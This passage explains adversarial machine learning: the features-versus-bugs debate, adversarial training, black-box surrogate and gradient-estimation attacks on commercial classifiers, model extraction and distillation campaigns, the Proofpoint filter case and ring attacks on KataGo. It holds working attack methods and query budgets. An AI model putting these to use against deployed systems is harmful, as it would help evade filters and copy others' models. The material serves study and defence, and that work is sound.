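| Altered, with random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with shifted wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The new classifier had never seen a correctly labelled cat, so it must have learned something about real cats from the alterations. This may also explain why attacks transfer from one model to another, since separate models trained on similar photographs tend to pick up the same faint patterns.

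The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to check the work. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that they reproduced many of the experiments and that no attempt failed. They disagreed more about what the results meant.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the alterations also carried weak traces of features people do use. A linear model restricted to robust features reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the randomly labelled pictures, so these traces explain part of that result. After training on the shifted labels, it reached only 6.8%, worse than guessing. The 43.7% obtained with shifted labels is therefore better evidence, even though it is lower.

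In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a new model on unaltered pictures that all had an older model's wrong labels, and it too worked on the normal test set. A classifier's mistakes evidently carry information about what it has learned, even when nobody has attacked it. The experiment with altered pictures may therefore be one case of a wider effect, in which a new model learns from an older one's errors.

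Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that seem to contain no useful features. The attack changed a picture so that one network misclassified it but ten others, trained separately on the same data, did not. It fooled the target network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, whereas the standard attack fooled a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. A classifier trained on these pictures with shifted labels scored 2.5% on ordinary photographs.

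Nakkiran also trained a network to distinguish all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and some wrong labels. A simple rule could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to each pixel, but the trained network failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 because it had fit the wrong labels.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. If some do, fixing every quirk in a model will still leave it open to attack.

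Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found both kinds in ordinary attacks. They compared the attacked network with four others that differed only in their random starting values. Very small changes often exploited quirks of the one network, while larger changes mostly altered features that all the networks shared. Attacks that rely on quirks are less useful to an outsider, who would normally have to develop them on a different copy of the network, and they are also fragile. When the team flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured pictures made by Nakkiran's method, 86% returned to the correct label, whereas pictures from the standard attack kept the wrong label 95% of the time.

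The same experiments weaken another result from 2019. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to keep only the features that an attack-resistant network used, and found that ordinary training on them produced some resistance. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this with changes of up to 8/255, the network trained this way got 2.0% of attacked pictures right, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly against attacks. They found that the rebuilt pictures still contained fragile features.

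A newer explanation is based on how networks store what they learn. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), a network with n dimensions can represent many more than n features if most of them are absent from any given picture. The directions representing these features cannot all be at right angles, so a change along one also affects others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows in artificial settings that this overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable. The overlap could occur alongside the fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues, since the overlapping features may include both patterns people see and patterns they don't.

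### Noise that a network calls a cat

Salvatore and colleagues measured how far machine and human perception differ. They looked at all the inputs to which a network gives a class, such as "cat", a probability above 90%. To sample this set, they started from random coloured noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident enough. They then measured how many directions the samples varied in, using the participation ratio:

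d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance along one independent direction. If the samples vary equally in 3,072 directions, d is 3,072, and if they vary along a single line, d is 1.

Each CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. The participation ratio measures roughly how many directions a set of pictures varies in. It was about 10 for real photographs from one class and about 3,060 for an ordinary network's samples, most of which still looked like noise to a person. Similarly, samples for CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, varied in as many directions for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters.

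If the cat set extends in almost every direction, any photograph of a dog probably lies close to it. Salvatore and colleagues calculated the distance for an idealised set shaped like an ellipsoid. As the set's dimension rose to the full 3,072, the expected squared distance from a random point fell from about 500 to about 50. They then tested 18 networks and found that the more resistant ones had lower-dimensional sets. The most resistant still had a participation ratio of about 250. In a few of their classes, where the ratio was between 80 and 140, samples grown from noise began to look recognisably like a deer, dog or horse.

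The correlation is useful evidence, but it is harder to tell which causes which. A fragile network becomes confident after only a small change, so samples that start as noise will keep most of the noise's variety. The high participation ratio may therefore partly measure the fragility it is supposed to explain. The human side of the comparison is also narrow because it uses only photographs from the dataset, while people also recognise cats in drawings and cartoons.

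Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist. Defenders can start work before the question is settled, but the answer affects what the model would lose in a repair. If adversarial examples exploit a quirk, engineers could in principle remove it without losing anything, but if they exploit a useful feature, removing it takes away information that made the model accurate.

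### Training against the attack

The main defence, adversarial training, attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answers. It solves two nested problems:

min over θ of E[max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

The inner problem is to find the change δ that most increases the current model's loss without moving any input by more than ε. The outer problem is to adjust the parameters θ to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. In practice, training uses the repeated gradient attack for the inner problem. If the attack takes ten steps, each round of training needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

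In a linear model, the worst attack lowers the score of the right answer by ε times the sum of the sizes of all the weights. In the example with 150,528 inputs, that was 5.9. Training against the attack therefore penalizes every weight, which tends to remove those that help only slightly. This may lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, because many slightly helpful inputs can add up to a lot of information.

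The early results did not show this loss of accuracy on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a network's error rate on attacked handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its accuracy on clean digits improved slightly. But they tested the network against single-step attacks, and handwritten digits are easy to classify.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 attack-resistant models with ordinary ones. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. The table gives averages, and its last two columns show the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

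| Pictures and largest change per input | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss against the best ordinary model | Loss against a similar ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because the best ordinary models often have better designs or more training data. About half of its matches are only approximate, but counting only the exact ones reduces the loss on CIFAR-100 to 14.0 points and barely changes the others. Even so, these models make fewer mistakes under attack but more on unaltered images.

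### Defences that did not last

Researchers have proposed many defences that need less computation, but other researchers have broken many of them. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In 2018, they and Anish Athalye bypassed defences that had appeared to work because they obscured the gradient.

Rounding every input to a few coarse levels is a simple way to block the standard attack, which relies on the gradient. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded picture the same, so the gradient is zero. But adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can look for them by leaving out the rounding when calculating the gradient and putting it back when testing the result.

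Researchers who propose a defence also have to test it by attacking it, and Engstrom and colleagues note that even very rigorous researchers accidentally use attacks that are too weak. The public benchmark *RobustBench* therefore tests every model with the same four attacks, together known as AutoAttack. In a large study, almost every defence was less robust against AutoAttack than its original publication had reported. These results are still only upper limits on robustness, because a better attack may succeed where these four fail, and the benchmark's maintainers invite outsiders to try attacks designed for a particular model.

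In 2020 Lohn judged that defenders appeared to be losing. Accuracy under these attacks, called robust accuracy, has improved a good deal since the first ordinary networks, which score close to 0%. The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison, by Amini and colleagues, has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) puts a network by Bartoldson and colleagues at the top of the same leaderboard. Bunzel's comparison includes no CIFAR-10 models newer than 2024.

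An attacker can still make this model misclassify about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise get right, and an attacker who is free to choose the picture needs only one of those. The score covers only changes of up to 8/255 per input. When Crawford and colleagues allowed 32/255, attacks on an adversarially trained network mostly succeeded by altering features it shared with other networks. If it does not matter that people can see the change, attackers can ignore the limit, for instance by putting a sticker on a road sign.

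## Attacking a classifier seen only through its answers

Lohn could calculate the classifier's gradient, but an attacker without the parameters sees only the model's answers. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) showed that those answers can be enough to attack it. The attacker uses them to train a surrogate model, builds adversarial examples on the surrogate, and sends those examples to the real target.

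### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

In this attack, the target returns only a label, such as "7", without a probability. The attacker starts with a few pictures like those the target classifies. For one experiment, Papernot and colleagues wrote 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, ten of each. The target labels these pictures, and the attacker trains a small neural network on the labeled pictures.

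A hundred pictures are too few to show where the target draws the line between one digit and another, so the attacker needs more queries. Random noise did not work. Surrogates trained on the target's answers to noise failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like handwriting. The attacker therefore makes new pictures from the old ones:

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_y(x))

F_y is the surrogate's output for the label y that the target gave to picture x, and λ is a step size, set to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula resembles the fast gradient sign method, but it is used here to find informative queries to the target. Each picture moves in the direction that changes the surrogate's output fastest. The target's answer to the new picture then helps to correct the surrogate where it matters most.

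The attacker adds the new pictures to the old ones, gets them labelled, retrains the surrogate and repeats. Each round doubles the collection, so starting from 100 pictures, six rounds take 6,400 queries. A version that uses fewer queries doubles the collection for three rounds, then makes new pictures from only 400 randomly chosen ones in each of three more rounds, for a total of 100 × 2³ + 3 × 400 = 2,000 queries.

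### Results on three commercial services

Papernot and colleagues tested services run by MetaMind, Amazon and Google that train a classifier on labelled data a customer uploads, without revealing the classifier's parameters. The researchers uploaded a standard collection of handwritten digits, then attacked the resulting classifiers as an outsider would.

MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples when the surrogate's training started from 150 digits in the collection's test set, and 78.72% when it started from the trackpad digits. The trackpad surrogate classified only 67% of ordinary digits correctly, but it was good enough to guide an attack. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that the other two services misclassified, for two kinds of surrogate.

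| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.4% | 96.2% | 84.5% | 88.9% |
| 2,000 (cheaper version) | 95.7% | 95.8% | 91.6% | 97.7% |
| 6,400 | 96.8% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 92.1% |

The newspaper's comment filter uses logistic regression. Amazon's documentation indicated that its service also used logistic regression, which may be why such a simple surrogate did so well after 800 queries. The researchers never found out what kind of model Google used.

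The test was easy in some ways. Each pixel could change by 0.3, about ten times the limit of 8/255 that researchers usually set for CIFAR-10. People can still read the digits, but they would notice the change. Against a target the researchers trained themselves, increasing the change from 0.25 to 0.5 raised the attack's success rate from 22% to 85%.

The researchers had also chosen the training data, and most of their surrogates started from digits in the same collection. The trackpad experiment is therefore the best evidence of what a real outsider could do. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that Google's ready-made image classifier, Cloud Vision, is a different kind of target because Google trained it on large amounts of its own data. An outsider knows much less about that data than about a public set of digits.

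### Why an attack on one model works on another

Separate models trained on similar data tend to pick up the same faint patterns, and Papernot and colleagues looked for this similarity in the models' gradients. The fast gradient sign method would produce the same attack for two networks whose gradients had the same sign at every pixel. The gradient signs of the surrogates and the target were strongly correlated, mostly in the middle of the picture, where the digit is.

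A surrogate can help an attacker even if it only partly matches the target. In the linear classifier with 150,528 inputs, an attacker who knew every weight could move the score by 5.9 with an invisible change. If the attacker has only a surrogate, and a fraction p of its weights have the same sign as the target's, the matching inputs push the score the right way and the others push it back, so the score moves by 5.9 × (2p − 1). With 55% of the signs matching, that is 0.59, or about 39 times the typical effect of random signs. But to move the score by the full 5.9, the attacker would have to change every input ten times as much. This is one reason attacks through a surrogate tend to need larger changes.

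The attacker's model and the target can be of different types. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that adversarial examples transferred between neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

Attacking through a surrogate can even work better than using the target's own gradient. Papernot and colleagues trained networks against attacks of two sizes, then attacked each network with the fast gradient sign method. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

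| Change used in training | Change used in attack | Attack built on the target itself | Attack built on a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.1% | 38.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.3% | 71.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.6% | 10.3% |

In the first two rows, the attacker without the target's parameters did better than the attacker who had them. Training against small changes had made the target's gradient uninformative near the training pictures, but had not removed the errors slightly further away. The surrogate had not been trained this way, so its gradient still pointed towards those errors. Training against the larger change did protect the target, at least against attacks of the same size, and the surrogate no longer helped the attacker.

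### When transfer fails

Transfer also fails when the attack exploits a quirk of the surrogate, as Nakkiran's adversarial examples did. It is less reliable when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) tested attacks on leading chatbots that accept pictures. The attacker uses downloaded models to alter a picture so that the chatbot will describe something else. An attack counted as a success if the chatbot's description was similar enough to the intended one. As the required similarity rose, success rates fell, and at the strictest settings many approached zero. Even successful attacks could leave details of the original picture in the description. The paper also warns against applying a result from one version of a model to another version in the same family.

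High success rates may partly reflect the choice of test. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), researchers commonly build attacks on a single ordinary network and test them on other undefended ones, which can overestimate how well attacks transfer. Still, some commercial systems are vulnerable. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) used a public classifier to fool Baidu's cloud service, which recognises more than 100,000 categories, but the test covered only 60 pictures.

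It is hard to predict which surrogate will work. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 attack-resistant models and took one from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate. It concluded that a surrogate's resistance did not predict how well attacks built on it transferred. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack, and a study of only ten surrogates could easily miss a moderate relationship.

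### Estimating the gradient without a surrogate

An attacker can estimate the target's gradient from its answers instead of relying on transfer. In the comment filter, an advertisement with two links gets a probability of 0.73. If the site shows that adding one headline word lowers this to 0.62, the advertiser knows to add more. If the site shows only whether it hid the comment, the advertiser learns nothing from the first word, because the filter hides the comment either way.

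Testing every input of a colour picture separately, once slightly higher and once slightly lower, would take 301,056 queries for a single gradient. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* reduces this by changing all the inputs at once in random directions:

g ≈ (1 / 2σn) · Σ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

Each uᵢ is one of n random directions, σ is the size of the change, and f is the probability that the target returns for the label the attacker wants. The estimate g is noisy, but a roughly correct direction is enough. In tests on an ImageNet classifier, the median attack took 11,550 queries to produce the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

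If the classifier returns only its top label, the attacker can submit many noisy copies of the picture and use the share that get the wanted label in place of the hidden probability. With this method, the median number of queries rose to about 2.7 million.

Those query counts are for one picture, whereas Papernot and colleagues used each surrogate to make 10,000 adversarial examples. The comparison unfairly favors the surrogate, because digits are simpler than photographs and any wrong answer counted as a success. But an attacker who plans many attacks still has good reason to build a surrogate first.

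### Copying a model through its interface

Some attackers want to copy the model itself, and three queries are enough if the comment filter returns exact probabilities. The formula ln(p / (1 − p)) turns a probability back into a score. An empty comment gets 0.50, so the constant is 0. A comment with one link gets 0.62, so the weight on links is 0.5. A comment with one headline word gets 0.38, so the weight on headline words is −0.5.

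Neural networks are harder to copy exactly. Papernot and colleagues cite an attack by Tramèr and others that took 108,200 queries to recover the 2,225 parameters of a small network, or about 49 queries per parameter. Papernot and colleagues used 2,000 queries to train surrogates with more than 100,000 parameters, but these surrogates only approximated the target.

*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of the security of hosted models, makes the same distinction between recovering parameters and imitating behaviour. Attackers have recovered some parameters even from commercial language models. At each step, such a model multiplies a list of several thousand internal numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for every possible next piece of text. There may be 100,000 of these scores, but they can vary in no more independent directions than there are internal numbers. An attacker who collects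 enough lists of scores can count these directions to learn the length of the internal list, known as the model's width. In 2024 researchers extracted the matrix itself from commercial models, as *DistillGuard* (2026) notes, but they did not recover the other layers.

An attacker can also find out which model an application uses. According to *From Models to Services*, a tool called LLMmap distinguishes 42 versions of language models with over 95% accuracy in eight interactions, even when the application adds hidden instructions. An attacker who knows the version can use another copy of the same model to prepare an attack.

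Imitation has become the bigger commercial problem. It is usually done by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. *DistillGuard* notes that this requires no knowledge of the target's design. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*.

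These campaigns support the claim that attackers don't need insider knowledge, since ordinary answers were enough. They are a weaker example of an attack without deception, because the attackers misled Anthropic about who its customers were. The copying would work just as well from an honest account, though.

### The Proofpoint e-mail filter

Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial mail filter, used to reveal its model's scores in the header of each message, the technical part that mail programs normally hide. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) published code for collecting the scores and training a copy of the model.

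MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes the steps. The researchers sent many messages through the filter and recorded each one's score, which ran from about 1 to 999 and was higher for safer mail. They trained a neural network to predict the score from a message's words. They then searched this copy of the filter for words that raised the score, such as "asset" and "calculation", or lowered it, such as "unsub". The real filter gave higher scores to messages written with this knowledge.

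Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how an outsider could see the scores in the headers of delivered mail, which only the recipient would normally see. If someone wrote to an address that did not exist, the customer's own mail server could return the message to the sender with the scores still attached. Customers could prevent this by having Proofpoint reject mail to unknown recipients, which the company already recommended.

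Proofpoint also argued that the attack achieved little because the copied score did not directly decide what to block, the company updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also used a newer filter that adjusted to each recipient. MITRE nevertheless reports that the researchers bypassed the system. There is good evidence that they learned what one part of the filter scored favorably, but weaker evidence that their messages would have reached a typical customer's inbox.

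### What the vulnerability number covers

The case received a number, CVE-2019-20634, in the public list that security teams use to track software flaws. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) explain in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that such a number usually belongs to a product and identifies the affected versions. A scanner can then read the version installed on a computer, look up its known flaws and recommend an update.

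That procedure doesn't suit this flaw. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* lists the product as affected "through 2019-09-08", while Proofpoint wrote in 2020 that all versions were affected. Proofpoint offered settings changes, including an option to leave out the header. This option stops the leak but doesn't change what the model has learned. The same words would still help a message until Proofpoint changed the model, and an attacker who had already copied the model would keep the copy.

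The company rated the flaw's severity at 3.7 out of 10, treating it as a leak. It recorded a low impact on confidentiality and none on integrity, so the rating does not account for the possibility that an attacker could get harmful mail accepted. The company also recorded that an attacker needs no privileges and no action by a user, which agrees with the claim that attacks on learning need no inside access and no deceived person. The attack could work even if the customer's software was up to date, but only if it was poorly configured.

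CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published a more general notice in March 2020. It described adversarial examples as a vulnerability in the way gradient descent trains neural networks. CERT/CC listed no vendor, gave no severity score and said it knew of no specific practical solution. The notice may describe the underlying problem better than the Proofpoint entry does, but it doesn't identify a software version for an administrator to replace. Spring and colleagues add that US government rules about patching "known" vulnerabilities are usually understood to cover only those with CVE numbers. Flaws in what a model has learned can easily fall outside those rules.

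### What an outsider still has to know

Papernot and colleagues' attacker knew that the target classified handwritten digits, what image size it accepted and which ten labels it could return. The attacker also needed a few realistic examples and the target's answers. The surrogate's design mattered less, but more than the researchers suggest. In one comparison, success rates ranged from 43% to 76%, and the worst surrogates lacked the layers that networks normally use for images.

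For other products, attackers must do more work to find out what the inputs look like. MITRE describes researchers who attacked an antivirus product from Kaspersky, which extracts features from a file on the user's computer and sends them to a model on the company's servers. The researchers had the product label a collection of files and trained a surrogate on the labels. They also reverse-engineered the program on their own computer to see which features it extracted. Most of their altered malware escaped detection. The attack required technical skill, but any customer could have obtained the same program.

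An attacker who knows more about the target's data can do without its answers. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) considers an attacker who never queries the target but knows which features it uses and has labelled data from a similar source. This knowledge may be public, as with a standard dataset, or available only to insiders.

### Making the answers less useful

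Hiding probabilities is the simplest defence. It stops the three-query copy of the comment filter, and in the tests on ImageNet it made direct attacks take more than 200 times as many queries. It does not stop attacks that use surrogates. Papernot and colleagues built theirs without using the probabilities that Amazon returned. Customers may also want the scores. Proofpoint's customers mostly used the header containing them to see how the filter had judged a message.

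Query limits force an attacker to take longer or use more accounts. With a limit of 100 queries a day, one account would need 20 days to train the 2,000-query surrogate and 74 years to run the median attack that uses only labels. Twenty accounts could train the surrogate in a day. The campaigns against Claude averaged about 670 exchanges per account, and The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) reports that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

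Owners can also monitor queries for suspicious patterns. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes that each query in a copying campaign may look normal, so the detector has to examine a whole series. But *Caliber* (2026) warns that legitimate heavy users can produce similar traffic, and the network that attacked Claude mixed its queries with those of unrelated customers.

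Even so, a determined owner can make copying much harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new measures have cut the data copiers take by 90 to 99%. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company restricted access to Claude's written reasoning, blocked extraction attempts with a classifier whose false-positive rate is below 0.1%, banned or charged persistent abusers, and turned away significant revenue.

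None of this stops an attacker who develops the attack entirely on downloaded models and contacts the target only to deliver it. The owner then has to rely on the model's own resistance, which is hard to measure because nobody can test every possible surrogate. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends trying at least three, including one that closely resembles the owner's model and one that does not.

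## A superhuman Go program beaten by a weak opponent

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones, removing it from the board, by filling the last empty crossing next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The best programs have been stronger than any human for years, and KataGo was the strongest one that anyone could download in 2022.

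In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that won 97% of its games against KataGo, which was set to play at a level no human could match. The program that beat KataGo lost to a beginner. This is an evasion attack, but unlike someone altering a photograph, the attacker could only make legal moves, so it had to steer the game towards positions that KataGo misjudged. A program trained to do this is called an adversarial policy.

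### How KataGo learned, and what it rarely saw

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Before choosing a move, KataGo also searches by following likely continuations and evaluating the positions they lead to. Each step of this search is called a "visit", and more visits make KataGo stronger. With a single visit, it plays its network's top-rated move, at about the level of a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it surpasses the best humans at around 128 visits.

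KataGo learned through self-play. Two copies of the current network play each other, and training then adjusts the network's parameters to bring its move probabilities closer to those the search produced and its estimate of the winner closer to the actual result. The improved network plays the next games. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from about 57 million self-play games.

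In theory, an idealised form of self-play arrives at a strategy no opponent can exploit. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and a network playing a copy of itself reaches only the kinds of position it steers towards. If the network wrongly rates a certain shape as safe, the copy that owns the shape doesn't protect it, and the other copy doesn't attack because it rates an attack as hopeless. Neither loses a game because of the error, so training gets no example that would correct it.

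### Training an opponent for one victim

Wang and colleagues trained the attacker by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker used KataGo's learning method but learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. They also changed the attacker's search so that it predicted the opponent's replies with KataGo's network, rather than with its own as a normal Go program does.

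The attacker started with random parameters and would at first have lost every game against the full KataGo, so it began by playing an early, weak version. It moved on to a stronger version whenever its win rate passed a threshold. After reaching the newest version, it faced deeper and deeper search, up to 131,072 visits.

The attacker had to be able to run KataGo's network on any position and read the move probabilities. It did not use the network's parameters or calculate gradients through it, so this was a gray-box attack. The attacker played about a million training games with 600 visits per move, and about half of those visits were to positions where it was KataGo's turn. That comes to tens of billions of queries, which an online service would probably not allow, so in practice an attacker needs their own copy of the program. Anyone can download KataGo, so the attack required no insider.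 It also worked on the newest version and did not require deceiving anyone.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass its turn when KataGo's network estimated that it was far ahead but it was actually behind under the scoring rules in use. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. After Wang and colleagues added a rule to stop KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the patched program.

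### The ring

The second attacker builds a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds the group with a closed ring of stones, and the attacker surrounds the ring with more of its own. The ring then touches only a few empty intersections. The attacker fills these one by one and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

A human player would see the danger early and capture the small camp or break through the outer line. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. In one game, the attacker began to encircle the ring at move 74, and KataGo could have saved it at any time until move 189.

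David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network passes information along connected stones and cannot detect when that information has gone all the way around a ring. It would then count the same empty points several times and rate the ring as very safe. Wang and colleagues tested part of this explanation by changing a single stone, which broke a ring but barely changed the state of the game. Many versions of KataGo then evaluated the position completely differently. So the ring causes the error, but the test doesn't show that double counting is the reason.

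The table gives the attacker's win rate against KataGo playing without the rule about passing. With that rule, KataGo did hardly any better, losing 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so they could easily be off by ten points. More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move even on a powerful home computer. The search also relies on the same mistaken network to decide which continuations to follow. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost, and it chose a losing move every time.

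Training the attacker took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, but a later estimate of KataGo's training lowers the share to 10%.

The attacker is poor at ordinary Go. A novice on the team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and reached about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. These games were slightly unfair to the attacker, because it still predicted its opponents' moves as if it were playing KataGo. Even so, the results form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, in which KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and beginners beat the attacker.

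### Other programs and a human attacker

Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These are low rates, but the best human players almost never beat either program.

A person could transfer the method better than the attacking program could. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on the server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically anyone.

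By comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 through ordinary play, but he had a two-stone head start and had prepared for months, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Before the match, Shin said that humans cannot beat AI in an even game, Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

Other people have used ring attacks against FineArt and Golaxy, whose owners do not publish their code. Finding the weakness took a lot of computing and a copy of a public program, but after that a person needed only to learn the idea to use it against a private one.

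### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked ring positions. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 400 games against KataGo with 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

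Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested further repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They had expected Go to be easier to defend than image recognition because an attacker can only make legal moves. Learning to resist attacks also should not make a Go program weaker against ordinary opponents, whereas adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures. The table shows how often newly trained attackers beat the repaired networks, and how much computing was used to train each attacker compared with its target.

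| Network attacked | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits | Attacker's share of target's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% (at 100,000 visits) | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and repair | 59% | 42% | 26% |

The first three networks are successive versions of KataGo. In early 2024 Wu added positions from the attacks on the December network, and the win rate of the attacker in the second row fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 attacker for 293 more GPU-days, after which it won 75% of games with a larger, longer ring. This last attacker was also better than the earlier one. At 65,536 visits it beat the December network more often than the attacker trained for that network did, so the rising win rates do not mean that the repairs made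 KataGo worse.

The December network also had a weakness that did not involve rings. The attacker set up a position in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture, because a rule of Go forbids repeating an earlier board position. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked much less well against deeper search.

For the last row of the table, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the network against the latest attacker and training a new attacker against the repaired network. After nine rounds, the network lost only a few percent of games to the earlier attackers, but the ninth attacker still beat it regularly. Another attacker, trained without access to the networks from the earlier rounds, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

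KataGo's network is convolutional, meaning that it combines information from neighbouring crossings layer by layer, which might explain why it fails to track a large ring. Tseng and colleagues also trained a vision transformer, which can exchange information between distant parts of the board directly. They trained it through self-play until it matched top professionals, but a retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Training that attacker took over four times as much computing as training the transformer, mainly because the transformer's training was short. They concluded that convolution does not cause the weakness and that self-play is a more likely cause.

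*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested the original attacker against a network that combines convolutional and transformer designs. According to Tseng and colleagues, this network is more robust than a similar convolutional network but still misjudges some ring positions.

### Could training remove every blind spot?

Go is finite, so KataGo has a finite number of blind spots, and in principle its developers could train them away one by one. The experiments partly support this. Training stopped each known attack, and over the nine rounds the repairs took only 282 GPU-days, compared with 5,114 for the attacks. Tseng and colleagues think training against enough attacks might make a Go program fully robust.

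Results on small boards also support the idea. KataGo plays almost perfectly on an 8-by-8 board, and the attackers never won there with a ring or a gift. Those methods worked only on boards of 11 by 11 or larger. Training can apparently remove the blind spots when it covers most of the game.

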